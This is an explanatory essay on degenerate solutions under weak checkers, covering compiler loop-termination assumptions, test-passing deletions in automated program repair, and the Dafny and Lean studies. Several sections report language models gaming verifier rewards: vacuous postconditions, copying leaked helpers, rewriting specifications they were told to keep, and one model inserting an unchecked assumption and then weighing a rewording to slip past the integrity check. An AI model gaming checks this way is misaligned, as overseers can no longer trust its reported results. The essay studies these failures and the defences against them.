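An optimizing compiler is supposed to make a program run faster without changing its behavior. In 2010, several compilers failed to preserve behavior because they assumed without proof that loops end, as the computer scientist John Regehr reported in his blog post *C Compilers Disprove Fermat's Last Theorem*.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ = bⁿ + cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Regehr wrote a function that searches for a counterexample with n = 3 and all three numbers between 1 and 1,000:

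```
fermat():
    a, b, c := 1, 1, 1
    repeat forever:
        if a³ = b³ + c³, return 1
        go to the next combination, starting again after the last
    return 0
```

There is no counterexample, so the function should run forever. Regehr put it in a program that printed a message depending on the result, then compiled the program with the Intel and Sun compilers. Both versions stopped and printed that the theorem had been disproved. Open64 and LLVM/Clang 2.7 gave the same result.

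The absurd result takes only a few steps:

1. The only way out of the loop is "return 1", so the program can never reach "return 0". The compiler deletes that line.
2. The compiler assumes that the loop ends.
3. The function must therefore return 1.
4. Nothing outside the loop uses a, b or c, so the compiler deletes the loop as well.

Every step except the second is sound. When Regehr changed an earlier version of the function to print the counterexample, the compilers had to keep the calculation, and the program ran forever.

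Compilers are designed to produce faster code, and the false assumption let them justify the fastest code possible. They were not searching for the shortest proof, since a compiler can leave a loop alone without proving anything. The case resembles a Gödel machine with a false axiom about its levers.

Compiler writers assumed that loops end because many useful optimizations move or remove loops, and no algorithm can decide for every loop whether it ends. *Trivial infinite loops are not Undefined Behavior*, a proposal to the C++ standards committee (WG21), says that compilers that made this assumption were violating the 1999 C standard. Regehr, in *Compilers and Termination Revisited*, found the C standard less clear. One of its requirements concerns the contents of files "at program termination", and a compiler vendor could argue that a program that never terminates meets this requirement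 vacuously, whatever the compiled version prints.

The 2011 standards for C and C++ then allowed compilers to treat most loops without visible effects as if they always end. On the stricter reading of the old C standard, the compilers' checker was faulty because it approved changes that the language did not permit. Since 2011, the C++ specification has permitted compilers to delete Regehr's loop, so the fault there is that the specification differs from what the programmer meant.

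C kept an exception for loops whose condition is a constant, which covers the version above. C++ did not, and the committee later protected only infinite loops with an empty body. A search with a possible exit, like Regehr's, remains unprotected. GCC preserved the loop in Regehr's tests, but Jelinek (2024), in the patch *c++: Implement C++26 P2809R3*, quotes documentation showing that when GCC optimizes code for C++11 or later, it now assumes by default that a loop with an exit will take it.

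### Repairs that delete the feature

Program repair research has better counts of how often a search returns degenerate solutions, although it checks solutions with tests, not proofs. The developers of GenProg, the system that "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They called a patch plausible if the patched program actually produced the right output on every test input, and correct if it removed the defect.

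| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible patches equivalent to a single deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The "deletions" include inserting a statement that makes a function return or the program exit early, which skips the code that follows.

Of GenProg's 409 incorrect patches, 304 were not plausible and were accepted because the checker was faulty. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts ignored the program's output and checked only that it reported a normal exit. For the programming language PHP, the test script was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch could pass by breaking the test script.

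The other 105 passed the tests properly without fixing the defect because the specification was too weak. Typically one test triggered a bug in some feature and no other test used that feature, so a patch could pass by removing the feature. One patch left gzip, a compression program, unable to decompress non-empty files. In libtiff, a check against integer overflow rejected valid input. The patches deleted the check, which brought back a security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

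Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It forces a branch to go one way, inserts an early return or deletes a statement. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg. It found correct patches for 3, compared with GenProg's 2, so removing functionality is sometimes the right repair. For the other 24 defects, Kali's patches passed the tests without correctly repairing the program.

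GenProg did not find real repairs when stronger tests made it search past the deletions it had found first. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg wherever it had produced an incorrect one. It produced 13 new patches, all incorrect. After two more tests excluded those, it produced none.

GenProg probably produced so many deletions because it could not make most of the real repairs. A later system, SPR, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could make only 3 of those patches. GenProg's deletions were mostly the only solutions available to it, rather than the first of several. The high share of deletions is therefore an example of the selection effect of a weak prover.

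Prophet improved the results on the same defects, generating correct patches for 14 of them. It learned from a large collection of human patches which kinds of change tend to be correct, then tried the more promising patches earlier. The order of the search therefore did matter once the search space contained real repairs.

The percentages do not apply to proofs. A test suite covers a limited number of inputs, and a deletion often survives because no test uses the missing feature. Requiring a proof that gzip recovers every compressed file would have exposed the damage, even if decompression was rarely tested.

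The problem is different when the specification leaves out a requirement. Suppose the specification for libtiff requires it to accept every valid image but does not mention oversized ones. Deleting the overflow check then satisfies the specification on every input. It also makes the proof easier, because a verifier no longer has to show that the check never rejects a valid image.

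## What do language models learn when a program verifier pays the reward?

GenProg started over on every bug, so a deletion that passed one set of tests did not make it more likely to delete code elsewhere. A language model trained on a verifier's results keeps what it learned from earlier tasks, so a trick that works on one task can spread to others. Tan ran this kind of training on Dafny tasks for a master's thesis at MIT and then read some of the resulting programs.

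### Training on Dafny tasks

Tan used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The 618 training tasks and 265 validation tasks were Dafny versions of exercises from APPS, a collection of programming problems. Each task consisted of an English description, a formal specification and a method with an empty body for the model to fill in.

The reward had three levels:

| Result | Reward |
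|---|---|
| The program builds, verifies and passes an anti-cheating check | 1.0 |
| It builds and passes the check but does not verify | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The anti-cheating check rejected any file whose preconditions or postconditions the model had changed. It also rejected commands such as `assume false`, which lets Dafny prove anything that follows.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times, in this case eight. It then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from that task in that round.

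The mean reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 by step 430. Programs that built but failed to verify earned partial credit, so the share that verified was between 53%, if all the failures built, and 58%, if none did. By step 500 the mean reward on the training tasks had reached 0.752, but on the validation tasks it had fallen to 0.539, which suggests that the model was overfitting.

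The partial credit was also a shortcut. A model whose programs always built but never verified would average 0.1, more than four times the starting score. Tan saw signs of this in the outputs, which drifted towards templates that compile.

### Returning zero and copying the answer

One of them was the program mentioned earlier that solves Cowbell Packing by returning 0. It ignores all three of its inputs, two integers and a list of integers. It also passes the anti-cheating check, because the model did not change the specification. The fault is in the formalization, which was finished before training began.

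In a task called Farm-area, the specification contained the answer. It came with a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea`, which takes the farm's dimensions a and b and computes ab − a − b + 1. The postcondition required the result to equal the helper's value, so the model simply called the helper:

```
result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
```

Tan classes this as specification hacking too, but this case is harder to judge because the program is correct. It gives the right number for the remaining area of a farm, so as software it is an intended solution.

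This is nearly useless as a training exercise. The training was meant to teach the model to turn a description into an algorithm, but the model could earn full reward by copying a function name. The solution is therefore degenerate only relative to the purpose of the training, which the Dafny file does not specify.

The two tasks also need different fixes. A few more postconditions would stop the model from returning 0 in Cowbell Packing. In Farm-area, the helper already returns the only acceptable value, so adding postconditions wouldn't stop the model from calling it. Tan would have to hide the function's body, forbid the call or drop the task.

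Some leakage is hard to avoid. If the task is to evaluate a formula, a complete specification has to contain that formula in some form. Leakage is easier to avoid in sorting, because a specification can describe a sorted list without describing how to produce one. Definitions that are correct but impractical fall in between. For example, a specification might define the Fibonacci numbers by their usual recursion, and a program that calls the definition would be correct but exponentially slow. The specification would have to limit running time to exclude that program.

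### What shorter outputs can and cannot show

Tan logged full outputs for five validation tasks at each checkpoint. Early in training, the amount of code the model added to these tasks fell sharply. The outputs also stopped changing much between checkpoints and soon resembled their final versions. Both patterns fit a model that has settled on short tricks.

Tan presents the inspection of five tasks out of 265 as diagnostic only. It shows that the model collected reward from weak and leaking specifications, but five tasks are far too few to estimate what share of the verified programs earned reward this way.

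Shorter responses alone are weak evidence that a model has found a shortcut. Ma and colleagues trained a larger model on Dafny with a specification it could not gain reward by changing. Its average response shrank from about 3,950 tokens to about 1,300, while more of its programs verified. Before training, the model spent much of its output restating the specification and describing its plans. It stopped because neither earned any reward, but the programs it submitted were still complete.

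### Cleaner tasks, lower rewards

Tan next tried to remove the bad tasks, this time starting from all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the Vericoding benchmark, including the APPS ones. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 scored each task from 0 to 3 on difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution it leaked. Tan kept nontrivial tasks with faithful specifications, even if they leaked a little of the solution.

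The filter left 1,149 tasks. It kept 196 of the 677 tasks from APPS (29%), the lowest share of the eight sources, compared with 58% of the tasks from the other seven. All the tasks in the first run had come from APPS. Not every rejected task had a faulty specification, since the filter also removed easy ones, and a language model assigned the scores, so some may be wrong.

A new run on the filtered tasks went much less well:

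| | First run | Filtered run |
|---|---|---|
| Validation reward before training | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| Best validation reward | 0.581 | 0.247 |
| Final validation reward | 0.539 | 0.097 |
| Final training reward | 0.752 | 0.090 |

Overfitting does not explain the late drop from 0.247 to 0.097, because the reward on the training tasks fell as well, from 0.197 to 0.090.

The gap between 0.581 and 0.247 doesn't measure how much of the first result came from shortcuts, because the filtered tasks were also harder by design, came from more sources and required a different output format. A model that took no shortcuts would probably have scored lower on them too.

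Tan's account of why the filtered run struggled says more about how shortcuts affect training. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the reward is simply pass or fail. A group of K attempts contains both successes and failures, and so has something to teach, with probability

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

With K = 8, if the model solves a task properly 1% of the time, only 8% of groups are informative. If the task has a shortcut that the model finds 30% of the time, 94% of groups are informative. The task with the shortcut therefore affects training about twelve times as often, even before accounting for which program is easier to prove. This is the same selection effect that a weak prover produces, but here it also determines what the prover learns. Once Tan had removed many of the easy successes, few informative groups were left.

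In a third experiment, the model could see Dafny's error messages and try again, with up to four attempts per task. A success on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75. Changing the specification or bypassing the verifier now carried a penalty of 0.5. The share of validation tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to a peak of 32.5%, and ended at 31.1%.

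Tan compares this 31.1% with the filtered run's 9.7%, but had also replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 30-billion-parameter one and changed the reward, the training software and the number of attempts. Tan therefore treats the gain as a sign that the whole setup is promising, not as the effect of feedback alone. The rise from 5.4% to 31.1% within the run is a fairer measure of what training achieved.

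Little of that rise seems to have come from repairing programs. In the logged validation episodes, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt. In training, when the first attempt failed, the model's later answers became empty or nearly empty in just over half of cases. Part of the improvement also came from better formatting. About 70% of answers did not follow the required format at the start, but almost all followed it by the end.

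### Grading the unfinished proof

A model can still learn after easy rewards are removed. Ma and colleagues gave failed programs partial credit for the proof obligations they satisfied, so two failures can receive different scores.

Partial credit creates its own shortcuts if the model can influence what it gets credit for. For example, adding the loop invariant `true` to a program adds an obligation that is trivial to prove. Ma and colleagues prevented this by counting the obligations in the original task before the model started, so extra invariants earned nothing by themselves. They also had to weight the obligations, because with equal weights, a program that had trivially true invariants and no proof of its postcondition scored about as well as one that proved the postcondition for a simple case.

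The scores for cheating were low enough that honest failure always paid better:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified after changing the specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission at all | −1.5 |
| Contains an unproved assumption | −2 or less |

The penalty for not submitting was necessary because, without it, models increasingly stopped submitting anything during the first twenty steps. Most early submissions scored near zero, so models lost no reward by submitting nothing.

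Before training, 10% to 45% of submissions failed the integrity check, depending on model size. Without having received any reward for cheating, the models rewrote specifications they had been told to leave alone, and a reward based only on Dafny's verdict would have reinforced this behavior. Under the scores above, failures fell in every run on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, and almost vanished for the largest model, which has 35 billion parameters.

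In one episode, the model worked out that the specification was impossible to satisfy. It then inserted an unchecked assumption to fill the gap in the proof, and the verifier reported every obligation proved. After the check caught this, the model considered on its next turn whether a differently worded assumption would pass.

On held-out DafnyBench tasks, the largest model wrote and verified 66.1% of programs before training and 93.5% after. With a pass-or-fail reward in the same setup, the figure after training was 71.0%. This run and Tan's filtered run are too different to compare directly, but the result suggests that Tan's difficulty was partly due to a shortage of training signal and was not an unavoidable result of requiring non-degenerate specifications.

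The 93.5% figure still depends on the specifications being good. The check establishes only that the model returned the specification unchanged, so a postcondition as weak as Cowbell Packing's would pass.

Another experiment by Ma and colleagues shows that verifying a formal program doesn't guarantee a working fix. The model had to fix a real issue in a Python project and verify a separate formal program that captured the required behavior. After training, 88.1% of the formal programs verified, but only 72.5% of the fixes passed the project's own hidden tests. A second model helped write proofs in those runs. Without it, the share of verified programs rose from 84.4% to 89.9% during training, but the share of working fixes showed no clear upward trend.

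### When the model writes the specification

In the experiments so far, a shortcut existed only if a task had a weak or leaking specification, or if the model could cheat the check. When the model writes the specification for a fixed program, every task has a shortcut, because `ensures true` is correct for all programs. As with the precondition "false" in the previous section, the proof takes one step and doesn't depend on the code.

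Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, measured how far models go down this route. They took Dafny programs, stripped out the specifications and trained models of several sizes to put them back. One version of the reward paid only for code that compiled and verified. A model trained on it produced postconditions such as these:

```
ensures 500 <= 5000
ensures "abc" == "abc"
ensures |rpn| == 0 ==> true
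```

Some of the weak specifications were less absurd. One program searched a square grid for the letter p. The reference specification, written by another language model, required the returned position to contain a p. The trained model's specification required only that both coordinates lie between −1 and the edge of the grid, so a program that always returned (−1, −1) would satisfy it.

Yan and colleagues then added a strength reward, given when Dafny could prove that a specification's precondition allows every input the reference allows and that, on those inputs, its postcondition implies the reference's. The table compares their smallest and largest models on 512 programs kept out of training. The last column assumes that every specification counted as strong had also verified.

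| Model and training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference | Strong share of verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, imitation of examples only | 33.6% | 18.0% | 54% |
| 0.5B, rewarded for verification | 92.8% | 20.7% | 22% |
| 0.5B, rewarded for strength too | 65.8% | 30.1% | 46% |
| 14B, imitation of examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% | 54% |
| 14B, rewarded for verification | 92.6% | 37.3% | 40% |
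| 14B, rewarded for strength too | 85.9% | 55.3% | 64% |

The verification reward raised the large model's verified rate by almost 30 points but its rate of strong specifications by only 3, so nearly all the extra successes were weak. The effect was even clearer in the small model, which matched a model 28 times its size on the rewarded measure, but with specifications that were much less likely to be useful. Again, the weaker prover had the larger share of degenerate successes.

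With the strength reward, the model produced somewhat fewer verified programs but many more strong specifications. The model trained with this reward on the grid program also covered the case where there is no p to find, which the reference did not.

However, a reward based on comparison with a reference stops rising once the specification is provably as strong as the reference, even if the reference was poor. *SpecRL* replaces the reference with tests. For each program, a language model suggests inputs, the program runs on them, and the model proposes wrong outputs that a carelessly written specification might allow. The reward depends on how many of these wrong outputs the specification rules out.

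The paper's example is the method `Max`, which returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. Its weak postcondition also allows the sum of the array. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the correct output is 5, and the paper's examples of wrong outputs are 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. For an empty array, its example of a wrong output is 99.

A specification earns 0.05 if the system can extract it from the model's answer, 0.15 if the file compiles and 0.30 if it verifies. Only verified specifications can earn the last 0.50, in proportion to the wrong outputs they reject. For `Max`, these rules give:

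| Specification | Verifies? | Wrong outputs rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detailed one that Dafny can't prove | No | Not tested | 0.20 |
| `ensures true` | Yes | 0 of 4 | 0.50 |
| At least as large as every element, for non-empty arrays | Yes | 1 of 4 | 0.625 |
| The same, and also one of the elements | Yes | 3 of 4 | 0.875 |
| The same, and −1 for an empty array | Yes | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

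The vacuous specification scores 0.50, compared with 0.20 for the serious attempt. Most serious attempts fail early in training, so a model can settle on writing vacuous specifications and take a long time to stop. *SpecRL* therefore gives a reward of 0 to any candidate that has a vacuous clause such as `ensures true` or `requires false`, contains an `assume` statement, or alters the program.

This removes the emptiest postconditions but still rewards weak ones that are easy to prove. For example, `m >= -1` is not vacuous, because it excludes −2. It is true of `Max`, easy to prove and rejects none of the four wrong outputs, so it would still earn 0.50. The tests do reward stronger postconditions, since each added clause that rejects another wrong output raises the score.

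The clearest example is a method that searches a list for an item with a given name. The reference specification says only that if the method returns "true", the item is in the list, and it rejects 2 of 8 wrong outputs. A model rewarded for matching the reference added a condition about the first item in the list. Its specification rejected 5 of the 8, and the reward gave no incentive to strengthen it further. The model trained on wrong outputs specified that the method returns "true" exactly when the item is present, which rejected all 8.

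Average gains were smaller. On 232 long programs unlike those in training, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of verified programs on a single attempt nearly doubled, to 10.4%. The share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 18.2% to 24.3%. With the paper's own version of the *Re:Form* reward, that share fell slightly, from 18.2% to 17.6%, so the improvement Yan and colleagues saw on familiar kinds of program may not carry over to harder ones.

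Better specifications also helped programs verify, even though stronger claims are harder to prove. When one method calls another, Dafny checks the caller using only the called method's specification. If the specification of `Max` guarantees nothing, Dafny can't prove much about any method that relies on `Max`, so a vacuous specification can keep other methods in the program from verifying.

*SpecRL* tested each half of the reward by removing it. Without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote weaker specifications. Without the reward for verification, the same model rejected more wrong outputs, 29.4% against 22.2%, but fewer of its programs verified than before training. This is a shortcut in the opposite direction, because the specification `ensures false` rejects every output, right or wrong.

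Under these rules, even a perfect score shows only that a specification closely fits the existing code. For example, a function meant to return the absolute value of x might have a bug and return x unchanged. A specification for the intended behavior, `ensures result >= 0`, then fails to verify and scores 0.20, while `ensures result == x` verifies, rejects every output other than x and scores 1.00. Yan and colleagues tested their trained model on six small programs with typical bugs. For three of them, it still wrote conditions that the faulty code could not meet, so Dafny rejected those programs. A user looking for bugs would want this result, but the model would have lost reward for it during training.

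## What happens when the theorem given to a prover is not the one intended?

In machine theorem proving, someone usually writes the statement in advance and the prover supplies only the proof, so the prover can't weaken the specification the way the models trained on Dafny did. It can still get credit for an easy theorem if whoever translated the problem into Lean made a mistake. Lean's kernel can't detect the mistake because it checks the proof only against the Lean statement.

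### A vacuous theorem and its proof

Suppose a textbook asks for a proof that the square of a nonzero integer is positive. The person formalizing it remembers that a nonzero integer is either negative or positive, and enters both as hypotheses:

```
theorem square_pos (x : Int) (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : x > 0) : x * x > 0 := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement, and the last two lines are the proof. Lean assumes all the hypotheses at once, so the textbook's "or" has become "and". No integer is both negative and positive, so the theorem is vacuous.

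The first line of the proof, `exfalso`, replaces the goal with False, which is allowed because anything follows from a contradiction. The second, `omega`, is a procedure for integer arithmetic, and it finds the contradiction between `h1` and `h2`. Neither line depends on the claim about squares, so the same two lines would prove any other goal with the same hypotheses, including x * x = 7 or the Riemann hypothesis.

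Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a less obvious case in an early version of CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite word made of the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N. The Lean statement defined "minimal" to mean that no natural number below N is a period. But zero is a natural number in Lean, and shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero is a period of every word and should have been excluded. Because it wasn't, the hypotheses contradicted each other, and a model's proof derived False from them without doing any combinatorics.

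### Omissions and arithmetic

A theorem that omits part of the intended conclusion is weaker and easier to prove. If it omits a hypothesis instead, it is stronger, so it is at least as hard to prove and may be false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that omissions typically make a problem easier, but that is true only of omissions from the conclusion.

In one example, the intended theorem is that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup whose size is a power of p.) The usual proof takes p = 13. The number of Sylow 13-subgroups must divide 24 and leave remainder 1 when divided by 13, so there is exactly one, and a unique Sylow subgroup is always normal. The Lean version did not require p to be prime or to divide 312. A prover could therefore choose p = 1, where the subgroup contains only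 the identity element and so is normal in every group.

Formalizers also drop whole parts of a question. In a problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants had to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds. Several versions of the benchmark miniF2F keep only the inequality.

In another CombiBench problem, a missing hypothesis instead made the theorem impossible to prove. The task is to prove that if the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in the plane is colored red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one red point, so the statement was false.

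Lean's arithmetic can also change the meaning of a statement that has no visible omission. One problem defines P = t² − 12t + 180 for t from 1 to 6 and claims that P = 160 exactly when t = 2. This is true for integers, but subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. If t is a natural number, t² − 12t is therefore 0 for every allowed t, so P is always 180 and the claim is false.

Lean defines division by zero as zero, because its functions must return a value for every input. This can create solutions that do not exist in ordinary mathematics. No real number y satisfies 5/y = 0, but in Lean y = 0 does, so a theorem claiming that such a y exists has a one-line proof.

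### An audit of five benchmarks

To find out how common such faults are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote 12 programs that inspect Lean statements. Some search for counterexamples, for instance by trying every integer from −10 to 10, and others try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. Most of the rest flag risky operations, such as division when the program cannot prove the divisor is nonzero.

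They ran these programs on 13 versions of miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench, counting copies and revised editions, with about 10,000 problems in total. The programs reported 4,833 findings. The defect was mechanically certified for 398 of them according to the paper's table, or 399 according to one passage in its text.

Dividing either number by 10,000 does not give an error rate. Seven of the 13 versions are editions of miniF2F, so the same faulty problem can count several times, and one statement can also trigger several warnings. Many warnings are false alarms. The researchers checked 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 13 were false. Half of the certified defects, 199, arise because ProverBench declares facts as axioms, which affects what a prover may cite more than what its theorem means. The count also misses faults that only a reader would notice,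 such as a formal statement that omits the second half of a question.

Correcting faulty theorem statements raised provers' scores in some cases and lowered them in others. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems whose statements were provably defective and repaired them. Two open provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, had solved none of the originals, which were impossible. After the repairs, they solved 3 and 2 respectively. On ProofNet, where many of the faulty statements were too weak, the provers' scores fell when the researchers switched to a corrected edition.

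The 20 problems show that impossible statements can hide some ability. The researchers selected these problems for being broken, so the results cannot be used to estimate how far off a whole benchmark's score is. The two effects can also partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements are sound.

### Erdős problem 124

The best-known case of a theorem that was easier than people thought involves problem 124 on a website that collects the open questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle, a theorem prover made by Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for it in late November 2025.

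Some numbers have only 0s and 1s as digits when written in base d, which makes them sums of distinct powers of d. Suppose we have several different bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of such numbers, using at most one from each base.

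Erdős posed two versions of the problem. The harder one, from a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li, allows only powers from dᵏ upwards, with k at least 1, and requires that the bases have no common factor. The easier one, from 1997, also allows d⁰ = 1. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that this omission made the problem a consequence of a known result, Brown's criterion.

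The argument is short enough to give in full:

1. List the powers of all the bases in increasing order. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27.
2. Let x be any power in the list, and let S be the sum of all the powers before it. For each base d, the powers of d before x add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), where dᵐ is the next power of d. Since dᵐ is at least x, this is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
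3. The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so S is at least x − 1.
4. Suppose the powers before x can make every integer from 0 to S. By adding x, they can also make every integer from x to S + x. Since x is at most S + 1, there is no gap between the two ranges.
5. Repeating this for each power in turn reaches every natural number.

The argument fails at its first step for the harder version. Without any 1s, the smallest power is at least 3, so no combination of powers can make 1 or 2.

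Within hours, mathematicians worked out what Aristotle had proved in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server. Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the Lean statement was right, and for someone to check that the literature did not already contain a solution. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. But it was the easier version of the problem, about as hard as a competition problem, and the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version.

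The Lean statement had a separate fault. It came from Google DeepMind's library of formalized open problems, which *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes, and initially included an unintended hypothesis. Aristotle's proof did not use that hypothesis, so the proof also covered the problem as the website stated it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues class problem 124 as a misformalization, but Bloom's reply suggests that the main problem was in the source. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 and written it down wrongly. If so, comparing the Lean code with the 1997 text would not have revealed the mistake. Bloom also mentioned weak evidence the other way. The 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, so its authors may have missed it. The library now contains both versions as separate theorems, in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*.

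Problem 728 had a similar flaw. For given positive numbers ε and C, it asked for natural numbers a, b and n that satisfy these conditions:

- a and b are both greater than εn;
- a + b is greater than n + C log n;
- a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!.

Read literally, the problem has easy solutions with n = 1, a = b + 1 and b greater than ε. The second condition holds because log 1 = 0. The third holds because the quotient, (2b)!/(b!(b + 1)!), is a Catalan number and therefore a whole number. *Formal Conjectures* describes the repair, which limits the problem to small ε and adds an upper limit, a + b < n + C′ log n, for any C′ greater than C. The upper limit rules out n = 1, because a + b would have to be both above and below 1.

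The problem was still worth solving despite the flaw. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Aristotle completed a proof on 6 January 2026, building on a response from GPT-5.2 Pro. The paper describes this as the first recognized case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem that had no earlier solution in the literature.

### Why weak statements get solved first

Aristotle received the easy version of problem 124, so it did not pass over a harder proof. The selection was instead among problems. An accidentally weak statement can be far easier than the others in a large collection, so a prover tends to settle it first. Because of the selection effect described earlier, misstatements can then make up a large share of the successes.

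The maintainers of Google DeepMind's library of Lean statements regularly run AlphaProof, the company's theorem prover, on the whole collection and inspect what it proves or disproves. *Formal Conjectures* reports that this inspection "primarily reveals misformalizations", which are formal statements that differ from the intended ones. By late 2026 the library held 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open problems, and its contributors had fixed 291 misstatements. They traced 252 of these to the translation into Lean and 39 to gaps or errors in the informal text.

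Most misstatements do not give a prover an easy win, however. The maintainers audited 100 statements chosen at random from those that were not open problems, and found at least 14 that did not match their source:

| Effect of the misstatement | Statements |
|---|---|
| Still a valid problem, at least as hard | 7 |
| Impossible to prove | 4 |
| Weaker than intended | 3 |

A prover that only looks for proofs will never prove the four impossible statements, but it is more likely to prove the three weak ones. Its successes therefore give a misleading picture of what usually goes wrong, and the impossible statements can stay in a benchmark for years, lowering every prover's score.

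That changes when a disproof also counts as a success, because disproving a misstated theorem can then become another shortcut. The false claim about 997 points, for example, is impossible to prove but easy to disprove by putting all the points in one place.

Misstatements need not dominate a collection once people have cleaned it up. Google's systems solved none of 100 randomly chosen open problems from the library in their first, modestly funded runs. They would probably have settled some if many of the statements had been trivially true or false.

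### How FrontierMath Erdős vets its statements

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) built FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark published by the research group Epoch AI, with these problems in mind. It contains 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, and a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean.

Bloom chose the problems from 652 open ones on the website, looking for those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. This makes it less likely that the set includes problems like 124, that nobody may have tried very hard to solve. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated his problems ambiguously, so Bloom had already had to interpret many of them. Where a problem still had several possible readings, Bloom picked the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest.

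Fifty of the Lean statements came from Google DeepMind's library, whose contributors wrote them before the benchmark existed. An automatic pipeline translated the other 18, and Bloom compared each with the original problem. A separate program accepts a proof only if its theorem is identical to the approved statement.

One change removed a different kind of shortcut. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colors are needed to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a color. The library's version left a blank for the answer, which a prover could fill with "the smallest number of colors that works". That is correct but uninformative, and *Formal Conjectures* acknowledges that Lean cannot check whether an answer is mathematically meaningful. The number is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each value.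 They did this to fit the prove-or-disprove format, but it also rules out the uninformative answer.

The first results suggest that few, if any, of the 68 statements are trivial. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt. Four solved nothing, and the fifth, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, solved two. Several of the models would probably have solved a statement as easy as the 1997 version of problem 124. GPT-6 Astra brought its total to five in further attempts with larger budgets. Bloom wrote an informal explanation of each solution, which gives readers a chance to notice if a proof has exploited the wording. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026.

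This evidence would not reveal a statement that is subtly wrong but still hard to prove. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) acknowledges that Epoch AI's staff are not Lean experts and that the 18 new statements may contain errors. Epoch AI was still looking for expert reviewers when it released the benchmark.

Careful review also cannot determine what an ambiguous question meant. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which a Google DeepMind agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in the library and resolved nine. Those nine came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. For two of the other three, the agent had settled only some of the parts or a variant.

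The remaining problem, 741, depended on the meaning of "density", the share of the natural numbers that a set contains. This share can keep fluctuating as you count higher, so mathematicians distinguish an upper density, a lower density and an exact density, which exists only if the share approaches a single value. The agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density was still open when Adamczewski and Bloom wrote, although the website already listed the problem as solved.

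## What happens when the proof checker itself can be fooled?

A fault in the proof checker can give a prover an easy success on every task, whereas a misstated theorem gives it only one. For example, a prover that gets Lean to accept a proof of False can then "prove" that 2 + 2 = 5, or any open conjecture, in one more line, because anything follows from a contradiction. The fault may be hard to find, but once a prover can exploit it, hard theorems take no more effort than easy ones.

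### Layers of trust in Lean

When people say that Lean has checked a proof, they usually mean that its kernel has, and the kernel checks only the end product of a longer process.

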